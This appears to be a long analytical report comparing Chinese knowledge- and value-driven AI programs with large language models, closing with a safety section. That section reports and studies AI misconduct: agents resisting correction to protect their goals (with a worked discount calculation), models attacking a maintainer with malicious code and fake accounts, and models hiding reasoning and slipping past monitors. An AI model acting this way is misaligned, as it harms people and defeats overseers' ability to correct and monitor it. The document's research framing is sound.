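"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens, and it trained the Coder version on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. The model could write a working program at the start of this stage because its earlier training data contained a vast number of programs. Absolute Zero is therefore good evidence that a large model can improve without new problems from people, but not that a machine can learn to reason from little data.

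Larger models also gained more. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The two larger models started with almost the same average score, so a higher starting point doesn't explain the 14-billion-parameter model's larger gain. On the kind of problems the models practiced, the smallest model stopped improving while the other two continued. Zhao and colleagues conclude that further scaling should help. On balance, their results support scaling more than they support BIGAI's slogan, although computation replaced some of the human-written data.

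The model generates its own tasks, which resembles what Zhu asks of general AI. But the designers fixed the reward in advance, and the model has no needs or values that make one program more worth writing than another. Most of the improvement also came from practice at solving tasks, and learning to choose them contributed little. When the researchers trained the general version to solve problems but not to write them, its average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The researchers suggest replacing Python with a simulated world or even the real one, which would bring the method much closer to Tong Tong.

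The researchers also reported several disturbing passages in the reasoning of a model they had trained in the same way from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one, which they call the "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This may be only a melodramatic description of the task, since the model was rewarded for writing problems that are hard to solve. But the rewards depended on results and format, so nothing in the training discouraged such reasoning. The researchers conclude that a system still needs human oversight even if it chooses its own tasks.

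### What Zhang Bo conceded

In 2020, Zhang Bo and colleagues wrote that neither symbolic AI nor neural networks could reach human intelligence alone. By July 2023, Zhang was calling ChatGPT a step toward general AI. The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2023) reported his reasons from that year's World AI Conference. He said ChatGPT behaved much like a person in conversation, which is the goal of AI as behaviorists define it. It also handled many tasks across an open range of subjects, whereas earlier programs had each done one task in a limited field. Zhang called this a major breakthrough.

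He also told the conference that he had lost his temper with it. He had asked an early version for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the right words, but when he asked again several times, it still gave him nonsense. He concluded that large models give unpredictable answers and don't correct mistakes that people point out. He said that people would have to fully understand how the models work inside to make further progress.

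The anecdote is good evidence that language models can't learn continually. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction is lost once the conversation ends unless the developers have added some kind of memory. The anecdote is weaker evidence that a model can't correct itself within a task, because modern coding agents regularly fix their mistakes when a test fails.

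Since then, Zhang has mainly called for AI that can act. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024) summarizes this as a move from "say it" to "do it". On September 20, 2026, he told pupils at his old school in Fujian that language models can talk but can't do anything, according to 东南网's *院士学长张钹返校* (2026), a local news report. He said developers could add action either by combining it with language and vision in one system, or by first building a model of the world from video and then adding language and action.

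Zhang's "can't do anything" is too strong, given GPT-6 Astra's results with robots, but his criticism fits the many household tasks that such models still fail. He also warned that investors' money would produce bubbles. He told the pupils not to build robots that merely turn somersaults, although BIGAI had shown its own backflipping robots six months earlier.

During that visit, Zhang said that a large model is a combination of knowledge and data, not simply big data. His group had defined the third generation of AI the same way. But in 2020 the group wanted designers to put knowledge in through rules, constraints and symbols, and he now seems to accept knowledge that a model has picked up from text, which is a real revision of the theory. Zhang told the pupils that the third generation must also achieve true understanding, but that is much harder to test than whether a system contains knowledge.

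### From RealAI to Shengshu

The careers of Zhang's colleagues changed more than his theory did. In 2018 Tian Tian, a former doctoral student of Zhu Jun, founded RealAI, with Zhu as chief scientist. 雷峰网, a Chinese technology site, has described it as a company that came out of Tsinghua. RealAI turned the group's research on altered pictures into a business, testing other companies' systems for weaknesses and selling defenses. In 2021 its researchers used glasses with a printed pattern to unlock 19 Android phone models through face recognition.

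Shengshu was founded in March 2023. Its founders include Bao Fan, another of Zhu Jun's students, and Zhu Jun is again chief scientist. In April 2024 the company and Tsinghua presented Vidu, a large model that makes videos from written descriptions. Vidu starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a video that fits the text remains. The first version could produce 16 seconds of video at a time.

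Zhu Jun's group published the underlying design, U-ViT, in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. U-ViT uses a Transformer that treats pieces of the noisy image, the text and the noise level all as tokens. After ChatGPT, investors wanted to pay for large models, so the group could try the design at a larger scale.

Vidu learns how a glass falls from videos of falling objects, without a rule about gravity, so it does little for the symbolic half of the third-generation plan. It fits the other half, which is to improve deep learning, and the video route that Zhang described in Fujian. In 2025 Zhu Jun's group and Shengshu presented Vidar, which adapts a video model to control two-armed robots. They reported that it needed only 20 minutes of human demonstrations on an unfamiliar robot. As with Absolute Zero, this small amount of new data followed a great deal of earlier training.

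Other Tsinghua scientists went directly into language models. 大象财局's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026), an article on the university's place in Chinese AI, notes that the founders of Moonshot, Zhipu and Baichuan, and a co-founder of ModelBest, either teach at Tsinghua or studied there. All four companies build large models. Tsinghua has therefore done at least as much to expand second-generation AI as it has for the third generation it announced.

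Some ideas have moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, listed what his company's models still lack to become general AI. According to 红网's report on the speech, *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (2026), he wants models to train themselves entirely, turning compute into "fuel for evolution", and to have ethics and law written into their "value function". Both aims resemble BIGAI's, but he would pursue them by improving large models.

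### Spikes for language models

The brain-inspired groups also knew about large models before ChatGPT. The Institute of Automation and BAAI had both presented large models in 2021. But spiking networks remained a mostly separate line of research at the Institute of Automation, with its own small tasks.

After ChatGPT, the two lines merged. In 2024 Li Guoqi and other researchers described SpikeLLM, a method for using spiking neurons in existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The SpikingBrain models, built from Alibaba's Qwen models, followed in 2025 and 2026. The technical work changed greatly, from studying what a spiking network can learn by itself to studying how efficiently it can reproduce what an ordinary model has already learned. The public argument changed less, since Li and Xu Bo continued to present the brain as the way to better AI.

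In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, a June 2026 interview, Huang Tiejun conceded more clearly than before that large language models already have a degree of generality. He thinks robots lack their own model of the physical world. He said companies can reasonably combine existing vision, language and action models for particular jobs, but a general robot should perceive, think and predict its actions within a single model.

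BAAI's recent products take the same approach. At its June conference, it presented Emu3.5, a large model for several kinds of data, along with software that lets AI programs run on 32 chips from 18 manufacturers, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). Zeng Yi's laboratory has stayed closest to the older program of building models from spiking neurons and brain areas.

### Two lessons from DeepSeek

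DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, gave both supporters and critics of large models something to cite. A feature that BIGAI sponsored in *Science* that March calls DeepSeek's success a "welcome development" for Zhu. It opens by saying that less is sometimes more, and puts the cost of building the chatbot at under $6 million. If a small budget could produce a rival to ChatGPT, then the need for huge amounts of compute was a smaller barrier than American companies had claimed.

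Zhu had made that argument nine days before R1's release, in his January speech at Peking University, so he can fairly claim some foresight. But the cost figure covers only the 2.8 million hours on Nvidia chips used for the final training of V3, the earlier DeepSeek model that R1 is based on. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Although the budget was small, V3 is a large model, with 671 billion parameters, almost four times as many as GPT-3, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

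Supporters of large models drew a different lesson from DeepSeek's R1. An article on 环球网 describes it as proof that better algorithms can get better results from the same amount of compute. According to the article, DeepSeek found a way for Chinese companies to continue with large models despite the chip controls. Caixin reported Tang Jie as saying that the release shocked the industry. His company, Zhipu, responded with better large models of its own.

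The two lessons are compatible, because a method can save compute without making scale useless. In the scaling law, the term $A/N^{\alpha}$ falls as the number of parameters $N$ grows. Suppose a better design halves $A$. With $\alpha$ near 0.3, a developer can then reach the same value with about

$$2^{1/\alpha} = 2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$$

times fewer parameters. But someone who makes the improved model ten times larger still halves the term again. To support Zhu's view, DeepSeek would have had to show that larger models stop improving, or that a different kind of system does better. It showed neither. Its success damages the claim that only the richest companies can compete, which is the part of Zhu's argument that concerns politics and money.

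### Zhu's speech on the AI bubble

Zhu stayed away from the World AI Conference, China's largest AI showcase, for seven years. He returned on July 19, 2026, to give an hour-long speech on the industry's expectations, and gave 晓静 the interview that appeared two days later.

In the published text of the speech, Zhu describes a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington that all benefit from the promise of general AI. In his account, the technology companies need capital, investors need a story about growth, and the American government wants a weapon in its competition with China. He thinks Washington tolerates the resulting bubble on purpose, because when it bursts, the data centers, power lines, chip factories and foreign talent will still be in the United States, just as the fiber-optic networks remained after the internet bubble.

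He accuses the industry of selling three mistaken ideas: that large models are general AI or nearly so, that scaling alone will produce it, and that AI may wipe out humanity. He also blames China's conferences and media for importing and amplifying these ideas. He called one form of this "Musk faith", meaning investors' blind trust in technology leaders' grand promises, and said 80% of what Elon Musk had announced hadn't happened.

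Zhu told 晓静 that a bubble forms when investors pay too much, too early, for the future value of an immature technology. His tests are whether the technology solves real problems, whether revenue justifies the spending, and whether the business can last. By his account, training costs keep rising, models quickly become outdated, and income doesn't cover the investment. He grants that bubbles also build infrastructure and attract talented people. He worries most that investors want projects they can package and sell quickly, which makes original research that takes five or ten years hard to fund.

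Much of this is plausible as economics, but his evidence for an American plan is thinner. He cites the flow of capital to the United States and a remark by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the greatest risk in AI is letting competitors get ahead. This shows that the government wants to win, but not that it wants a bubble.

Investors can overpay for a technology that works, so a bubble is weak evidence about whether language models can become general. Zhu took the sharp swings in technology shares that summer as confirmation of his doubts from January 2025, but his own comparison was to the internet, which went on to transform the economy after internet shares collapsed. At the same conference, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that there was no bubble in AI technology itself, though there were signs of one in the industry and at some companies, according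 to 第一财经's *学者论道AI浪潮* (2026).

Zhu added the bubble argument to his case, extending what he had said in 2025 about an American narrative. He restates his earlier technical case, and 晓静 found that his central judgment had not changed in three years.

Zhu's emphasis on social intelligence is newer than his program's work on the subject. He and his colleagues listed intent among five kinds of hidden knowledge in 2020, and by 2024 BIGAI was testing whether GPT-4 could infer other people's goals. Zhu now also wants an agent that understands responsibilities and rights and takes part in complicated cooperation, which fits BIGAI's move toward simulated towns and societies. Calling social intelligence the last barrier to general AI gives his program a goal that language models haven't clearly reached, now that they have reached several others he and his colleagues once set.

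晓静 also described the industry's reply. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic think large models can still improve a lot, while leading Chinese companies regard them as the most efficient tool available, even if they aren't the final form of general AI. She noted that both sides have interests to defend. Zhu's include BIGAI's state support and Tongxin, the chip company that had begun raising money that spring.

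She then asked whether Zhu's approach is far-sighted or an as yet unverified academic bet, given that Tong Tong has no proven business. By the commercial standards Zhu applies to large models, Tong Tong does worse than they do, since many people pay for language models. He could answer that a research institute should be free to spend ten years on a hard problem without selling anything. That defense is fair, but it means neither side can use revenue to settle the technical question.

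## Are knowledge-driven and value-driven designs safer than large models?

These scientists can defend their research on safety grounds even if it produces no sales and language models keep improving. If a value-driven agent were much less likely to do harm than a language model of the same ability, governments could reasonably pay for it even if it took longer to build. BIGAI promises general AI that is explainable, safe and good for people. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues similarly described third-generation AI as safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible.

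These promises combine four claims that need separate evidence, because a system can be easy to understand but have harmful aims, or have good aims but be easy to fool.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge makes decisions traceable | Zhang Bo's group; BIGAI, about Tong Tong | The knowledge people can read is what produced the decision, and there is little enough of it to follow |
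| Features with meaning make a system hard to fool | Zhang Bo's group | Attacks work because networks use meaningless features, and attackers can't fake meaningful ones |
| Built-in values are more dependable than later corrections | Song-Chun Zhu | Developers can specify the right values, and the agent keeps to them in new situations |
| A human-like mind is easier to trust | Song-Chun Zhu; Zeng Yi, in a version about moral feeling | Being like a person makes a machine deserve trust, and doesn't merely attract it |

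### Can people trace the decisions?

Neural networks compute with features, while people explain their decisions in terms of meanings. Zhang and colleagues see this gap as the main obstacle to understanding a network, and they distinguish two ways of closing it. Researchers can explain a finished network, or build one that people can understand from the start.

The Tsinghua group tried explaining finished networks too. One of its methods looks for the smallest part of a network that still gives the same answer for a picture $x$. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each output channel and minimized

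$$L(\theta_s \mid x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x;\theta)\,\|\,q(y \mid x;\theta_s)\big) + \Omega(\theta_s)$$

The first term is small when the reduced network $\theta_s$ makes nearly the same predictions as the full network $\theta$. The second penalizes the reduced network for keeping many units active. In the higher layers, the pattern of open gates depended on the category of the picture. But Zhang and colleagues admit that it's debatable whether explanations produced after training match what the network does, which is one reason they want to put human knowledge into the training itself.

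People can read the exact rules that a purely symbolic program used to reach its answer. In a combined system, they can do this only for the last steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that resembles a small version of Tsinghua's dual-space model. The network first predicts 112 attributes of a bird in a photograph, such as wing color, and then names the species from those attributes alone. A person who notices a wrong attribute can correct it, and these corrections made the final answers more accurate.

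In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues looked for the parts of the picture that had determined each attribute in such models and found that these parts didn't correspond to anything meaningful. People could see how the model got from "black wings" to a species, but how it got from the photograph to "black wings" was as obscure as in any other network. BIGAI's agent would have the same problem, since it relies on neural networks to work out that the pot is on the stove.

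Partial traceability is still useful. If a household robot puts the cat in the washing machine and its record shows that it classified the cat as a towel, engineers know that the error was in its perception rather than its laundry rules. With a single large network, they would first have to find out which kind of mistake it was.

A system with a large number of rules can also be hard to follow and maintain. The chess program Deep Blue had 6,000 adjustable parameters in the function that evaluated positions, and it examined 200 million positions a second. Every step followed a rule, but nobody could have traced all the steps behind one move. XCON, a program that configured computer systems for customers, had grown to 6,200 rules by 1987. That year, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that about half of the rules changed every year and that the program was becoming hard to maintain. A general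 AI would need far more rules than XCON to have common sense.

Defenders of symbolic AI can answer that people can check a decision without reading every rule in the system. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could list the rules behind a recommendation. Such a list is useful when a decision depends on ten rules, but much less useful when it depends on thousands of small considerations that add up, as many everyday judgments probably do.

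BIGAI claims in its brochure that Tong Tong is more interpretable than data-driven large models, but it gives no measurement. Researchers could easily measure interpretability by showing people the agent's record up to a certain point, asking them to predict its next action, and doing the same with a language model's written reasoning.

### Do meaningful features make a system harder to fool?

Zhang and colleagues argue that neural networks are easy to fool because they recognize meaningless fragments. If so, a system that identified dogs by their legs, heads and tails shouldn't mistake a mountain for a dog.

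There is good evidence for the diagnosis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabeled them with the network's wrong answers. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures classified many ordinary pictures correctly. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, so a network that ignores them may become less accurate.

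There is also some evidence that the remedy works, though it concerns accidental errors rather than deliberate attacks. Koh and colleagues tested their bird-identification models on photographs whose backgrounds they had changed. The models that used attributes, such as the appearance of a bird's wings, made fewer mistakes than an ordinary network, so attributes apparently help when the background is misleading.

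Deliberate attacks are a harder test because attackers can target the part of the system that detects wings or legs. The Tsinghua group's defenses against altered pictures contained no explicit knowledge, so they can't show whether such knowledge would help.

A system that reasons about meanings can still be deceived. If someone falsely tells a household robot that its owner has asked for the door to be unlocked, and the robot believes it, its symbols and rules will lead it to unlock the door even if they work correctly. Language models already have this weakness, and replacing text fragments with concepts wouldn't remove it.

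### Are built-in values more dependable?

Song-Chun Zhu thinks people fear AI mainly because they distrust large models. In a statement that Hannas and colleagues translated, he distinguishes trust in a system's ability from agreement with its values, and says that trust between people depends above all on shared values. He concludes that people can safely use large models in important parts of the economy only if the models understand what people value.

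Hannas and colleagues support Zhu by criticizing how developers correct language models. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, adjust its parameters accordingly and hope the improvement carries over to untested questions. But the model has no explicit "moral engine", and Hannas and colleagues think that to the model, "good" and "bad" are just words to predict. They cite a study in which the same model made very different ethical decisions when researchers gave it the same dilemma in different languages. In their interpretation, Zhu would replace such corrections and external "guardrails" with an internal requirement to act on values that match the users' own.

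Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao, psychologists at Beijing Normal University, made a related proposal in the journal *心理科学* in 2025, with some funding from the state key laboratory for general AI. They want developers to build AI systems whose architecture includes psychological mechanisms drawn from theories of how people form values and make moral decisions. Their proposal covers a system's goals, motivation and cognitive abilities, and how its social behavior evolves.

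Built-in values and later corrections differ less than they seem to. Training a language model on people's judgments changes the same parameters that produce its answers, so those corrections are built into the model too. BIGAI's developers would likewise have to choose their agent's values or train it to learn them from people. Their design differs mainly in keeping the agent's values in a separate part that determines which tasks it takes on. The weight the agent gives to health wouldn't change because somebody spoke to it in another language, but it might still fail to recognize that someone's health was at stake.

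BIGAI supplements built-in values with other safeguards. Its brochure describes a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and standards whose program starts with modeling values, moves to technical alignment, and ends with legal rules for robot behavior. The laboratory works on outside supervision as well as internal mechanisms. It also took part in a 2024 cybersecurity exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, with a platform that attacks large models to find their weaknesses. Large-model companies take much the same precautions.

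The brochure also claims that BIGAI's robotics laboratory with Tsinghua has solved the problem of making intelligent controllers safe and verifiable. As evidence, it says that robots violate their safety constraints less than 5% of the time. It doesn't explain what counts as a violation, but a rate near 5% would be far too high if the constraint were to keep away from a child.

#### A tidy room

Explicit values can still produce the wrong behavior. In a made-up example, a robot finds ten things on a living-room floor, including an inhaler that a grandfather with asthma keeps beside his chair. Its designers gave it two values, a gain of 0.7 points for each item it clears from the floor and a loss of 0.3 points for each minute of work.

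Sweeping everything into a wardrobe takes two minutes and scores $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 2 = 6.4$. Putting each item where it belongs takes 20 minutes and scores 1.0. Asking the family first and leaving the inhaler where it is takes 22 minutes, clears nine items and scores −0.3. The robot fills the wardrobe because that option scores highest. The table shows what happens as the designers try to fix this.

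| Action | Original values | Only items in the right place count | Health added | Work costs less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything into the wardrobe | **6.4** | −0.6 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Put everything where it belongs | 1.0 | **1.0** | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ask first and leave the inhaler | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **1.9** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

After the first correction, the robot puts the inhaler in the medicine cabinet, where medicine belongs. This would earn full marks in BIGAI's 2025 tidying test, which scores the share of items stored correctly. The designers then add a value for health, which subtracts 2 points if the inhaler is out of reach. Now every kind of tidying scores below zero, so the robot leaves the mess. It does what the family wants only after the designers reduce the penalty for a minute's work to 0.2 points.

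The robot was following its values the whole time. At first it had no value for the inhaler because nobody had thought to include one, and later the weights were wrong. Explicit values help because the designers can calculate why the robot did nothing and change the right number. But the designers have to notice each failure first, and a general agent would encounter far more situations than anyone could check.

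Zhu could reply that a real agent would have many values and would work out from the grandfather's behavior that he needs the inhaler. That would help, but the agent's safety would then depend on both its values and how well it infers what people need. Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on a lot of text about asthma and would probably leave an inhaler within reach. But they can fail in the same way as the robot when their developers train them with a badly chosen reward.

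### Robots that learn what people want

The best direct evidence from Zhu's side is an experiment in which robots learned a person's priorities instead of starting with fixed ones. Yuan, Gao and colleagues reported it in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2022). Zhu is the last of the nine authors, three of whom, including him, had posts at BIGAI.

The participants were psychology students at two Californian universities. Each commanded three simulated robot scouts in a browser game. The scouts had to find a safe path from one corner of an unknown 20-by-20-square map to the opposite corner. They could also pursue four goals along the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold.

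Only the student knew how much each goal mattered. The game assigned one of seven sets of weights, such as one in which a single goal dominated. The scouts began by giving each goal 25%. In each round of communication, every scout proposed a route, and the student accepted or rejected it. The scouts estimated how likely a student with the weights $\theta$ was to accept:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot f_1}}{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot f_1} + e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot f_0}}$$

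Here $f_1$ lists the expected progress toward the four goals if the team includes the proposed route, $f_0$ lists the expected progress without it, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the better option. In a made-up example, a route gains 2 points for time but loses 1 for devices, and $\beta$ is 4. With equal weights, the scouts expect the student to accept the route 73% of the time. If the student rejects it, they lower their estimate of the weight on time and raise their estimate of the weight on devices.

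The scouts also assumed that the student was trying to teach them. The student answered yes or no to each of three proposals, which allows eight combinations of answers, and the seven that the student didn't choose were informative too. The scouts looked for weights that would make the chosen combination a better lesson than the other seven.

Yuan and colleagues divided the students into three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third got a full explanation as well, for example that a scout ranked saving time above exploring the map and collecting resources. The scouts planned and learned the same way in all three groups.

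The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the goals agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs, and if no goals are tied, the correlation also shows how many of these pairs the scouts ordered correctly.

| Group | Correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities | Pairs in the right order | Did students get better at judging the scouts' priorities? |
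|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 3.6 of 6 | No |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 4.2 of 6 | Yes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 4.5 of 6 | Yes, the most |

Guessing would get three pairs right, so the scouts learned something from a few yes-or-no answers, mostly in the first quarter of the game. They learned more when they explained themselves, because students who understood the proposals gave more useful answers. The difference between brief and full explanations was too small to be reliable on this measure, but full explanations clearly helped students judge what the scouts were trying to do.

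Students who received no explanations watched the scouts for the whole game but were no better at judging the scouts' priorities at the end than at the beginning, which matters for claims about traceability. The explanations accurately described the scouts' aims, because the software filled in sentence templates from the same estimates that determined the routes. A language model's account of its own motives is not guaranteed to be accurate in this way.

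The final analysis included 135 students, 45 in each group. Yuan and colleagues excluded another 32 who had qualified to play, first 19 who failed attention checks and then 13 whose results were extreme. Removing extreme results can make a method look more consistent than it is. The researchers also didn't test whether better agreement about priorities led to better results in the game, and left that for future work.

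The scouts were a long way from general AI. Their designers chose the four goals, wrote the templates and supplied a formula that simply adds up the benefits. The scouts never had to discover that someone cared about a fifth goal, such as leaving an inhaler within reach. Li, Shi and colleagues note in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that work on value alignment by reinforcement learning typically depends on reward functions that people design in advance.

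The experiment also supports learning values from feedback more than specifying them in advance, since the scouts began with no priorities and learned them from corrections. The experiment's formula for acceptance has the same mathematical form as the one developers commonly use to train language models on people's choices between two answers. The scouts did, however, do better than a language model at showing people what they had learned.

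### Would an agent with its own goals accept correction?

An agent that acts on its own values may have a reason to stop people from changing them. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, because doing so helps it achieve the goal. He reasoned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called such aims instrumental goals.

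The earlier kitchen illustration shows how this could happen in BIGAI's design. The agent that cared most about satiety ate the sandwich, which scored 3.4. People would like to change its weights so that it brings the old man his cup, which now scores only 0.8. If the agent compares the two futures using the values it has now, accepting the correction costs it 2.6 points every time such a choice comes up. With one such choice a day and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the total loss is

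$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 2.6 = \frac{2.6}{1-0.99} = 260$$

The designers could add a value for accepting corrections, but it would have to outweigh these 260 points. If it were too large, the agent might misbehave on purpose to get corrected. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015). An agent that expects more value from being shut down than from carrying on has a reason to make people press the shutdown button, and one that expects less has a reason to stop them.

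None of this applies to Tong Tong as BIGAI has described her. For it to apply, an agent has to understand that people can change its values, predict what it would do after such a change, and take this into account in its plans. The published cycle from needs to tasks has no such step. But a system that could do most of what human minds can do would understand that its values could be changed and what would follow, just as people understand what brainwashing is and why they don't want it.

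Omohundro's argument applies to any architecture that pursues goals well enough, so it doesn't imply that language models are inherently safer. A model that answers a question and stops has little reason to preserve itself, but training models to pursue long tasks may give them more reason to do so. Zhu's design can't avoid the problem by leaving out self-generated goals, because he considers them a requirement for general AI.

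One promising answer is to make the agent unsure of what it should want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences and which start out uncertain what those are. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from the correction what people prefer. Yuan and colleagues' scouts worked this way. But a CUV agent has values of its own, and it values its own comfort whether or not anyone else agrees. BIGAI would have to decide whether its agent's values are estimates of what people want or simply what the agent wants, because the agent would have this reason to accept correction only if they are estimates.

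### Is a human-like mind easier to trust?

Zeng Yi thinks the safest AI would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, rather than rely only on values instilled from outside. He described this preference in an interview published by the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报 (2026) (*People's Daily*), where he also said that training on human feedback will probably not work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Zhu's plan, by contrast, designers specify clear values at the start, although Zhu also wants an agent's values to grow.

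The argument from empathy has some force. Most people don't need a rule against hurting a friend, and empathy can guide them in situations that no rule covers. But people with normal empathy also lie, take revenge and fight wars, and they often feel much less for strangers than for their own group. A machine that faithfully copied human motivation might have these tendencies too, along with the wish for status and the fear of death.

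In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety, divides the brain into parts that learn almost everything from experience, including the cortex, and parts that steer this learning with inborn drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Engineers could copy how the cortex learns and connect it to any drives they liked. The resulting AI might think much like a person but want things no person has ever wanted.

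Byrnes therefore considers two approaches. Developers could design their own set of drives and try to keep the system under control, or they could work out how human social instincts arise and build those in, perhaps without envy or spite. The second approach is close to what Zeng wants, but nobody yet understands how the brain produces these instincts well enough to program them.

Arguments about human-like motives apply only to AI systems that copy the brain circuits behind those motives, and much brain-inspired AI does not. SpikingBrain, for example, uses pulses to run a converted language model, so it has no more of a conscience or fear of death than an ordinary language model.

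People may also trust a human-like machine without good reason. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trusting behavior and from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves trust, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Wang Liang and Liu Yufei, philosophers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, argue that what people call trust in AI is really reliance on its expected performance. They warn that this reliance can become a false sense of security when people don't understand a system and project feelings onto it. They want systems that respond to human values and reasons, and a clear record of who is responsible for what a system does.

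BIGAI presents its agent as a small girl with a family. This invites people to project human motives onto the agent, although its appearance is no evidence of what its motives are.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the scouts that explained themselves understood the students' priorities better than the silent ones did, but the students trusted both equally. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the scouts always reached their destination and couldn't make a catastrophic mistake. If so, the students were judging performance, as Wang and Liu would expect. The experiment, which was Zhu's own, gives little support to his view that trust depends mainly on shared values.

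### What large models did in 2026

Critics of large models can point to several safety incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested agents' hacking abilities with internet access. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work about two months after reporting the incident, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. Other organizations had similar incidents.

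AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), which bears directly on Zhu's argument, examines an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful. Its ability to recognize harm apparently did not control its actions, which is the kind of gap a value-driven agent is supposed to close.

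But the institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, and newer Claude models attacked less often. The newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Developers monitor AI agents because they can't guarantee that the agents will behave well. Usually, a second AI system reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to stop harmful actions in time. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.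 When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

This weakens the best argument that language models are not black boxes, which is that they write out their reasoning in ordinary words. It also matters for Tong Tong 3.0, which displays its reasoning, because the display makes the system safer only if the reasoning shown determines its actions.

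Other evidence is more favorable to large models. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still got around the rules of every system they tried. Corrections after training therefore work to some extent, but not reliably enough to depend on alone.

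The alternatives have no comparable safety record, good or bad, because nobody has tested them at the capability of large models. Tong Tong hasn't attacked a software project, but has shown no sign of being able to. Language models from 2020 couldn't have done it either, and that didn't prove their architecture was safe. Several of the properties that AISI sees weakening do so because models are gaining abilities, such as solving a problem without writing anything down. A value-driven agent might lose those properties too as it became more capable.

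A fair comparison would give both kinds of agent the same tools and tasks, using versions that complete about the same share of the tasks. Researchers could then count harmful side effects, give the agents conflicting instructions, change their goals halfway through, and measure how many violations a monitor catches. BIGAI's simulator would suit this well, since an agent in a household can achieve a goal in many ways that leave someone else worse off.

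### Whose values?

Even an agent that reliably kept to its values would be safe only in the eyes of people who shared them. Hannas and colleagues think Zhu's program appeals to the Chinese state for this reason. In their account, China's leaders fear that large models will undermine the political system, because the models are hard to censor from above and nobody can see how they work. An AI with built-in socialist values, they argue, would stay within limits that suit the Party and reinforce its ideology, "potentially forever".

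Hannas and colleagues infer this motive from what the design would make possible and from the government's early concern with the safety of language models. They quote Zhu on "human value orientation" and on uses that affect the national economy and people's livelihood, but they don't quote him as saying that his agent should follow Party ideology.

Zhu told 晓静 in July 2026 that a general AI must act in line with human values and social norms. Most of the values in BIGAI's scheme, such as safety, privacy and responsibility, would be accepted almost anywhere. When BIGAI ranks Chinese ethics above other traditions, it appeals to thousands of years of Chinese thought and doesn't mention the Party.

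The values for society as a whole are more ambiguous. Democracy, civilization (usually "civility" in official translations) and the rule of law are also among the twelve "core socialist values" that the Party has promoted since 2012. People in many countries would endorse the same words but disagree with the Party about what they mean. A designer who turns "democracy" into a function has to choose one meaning.

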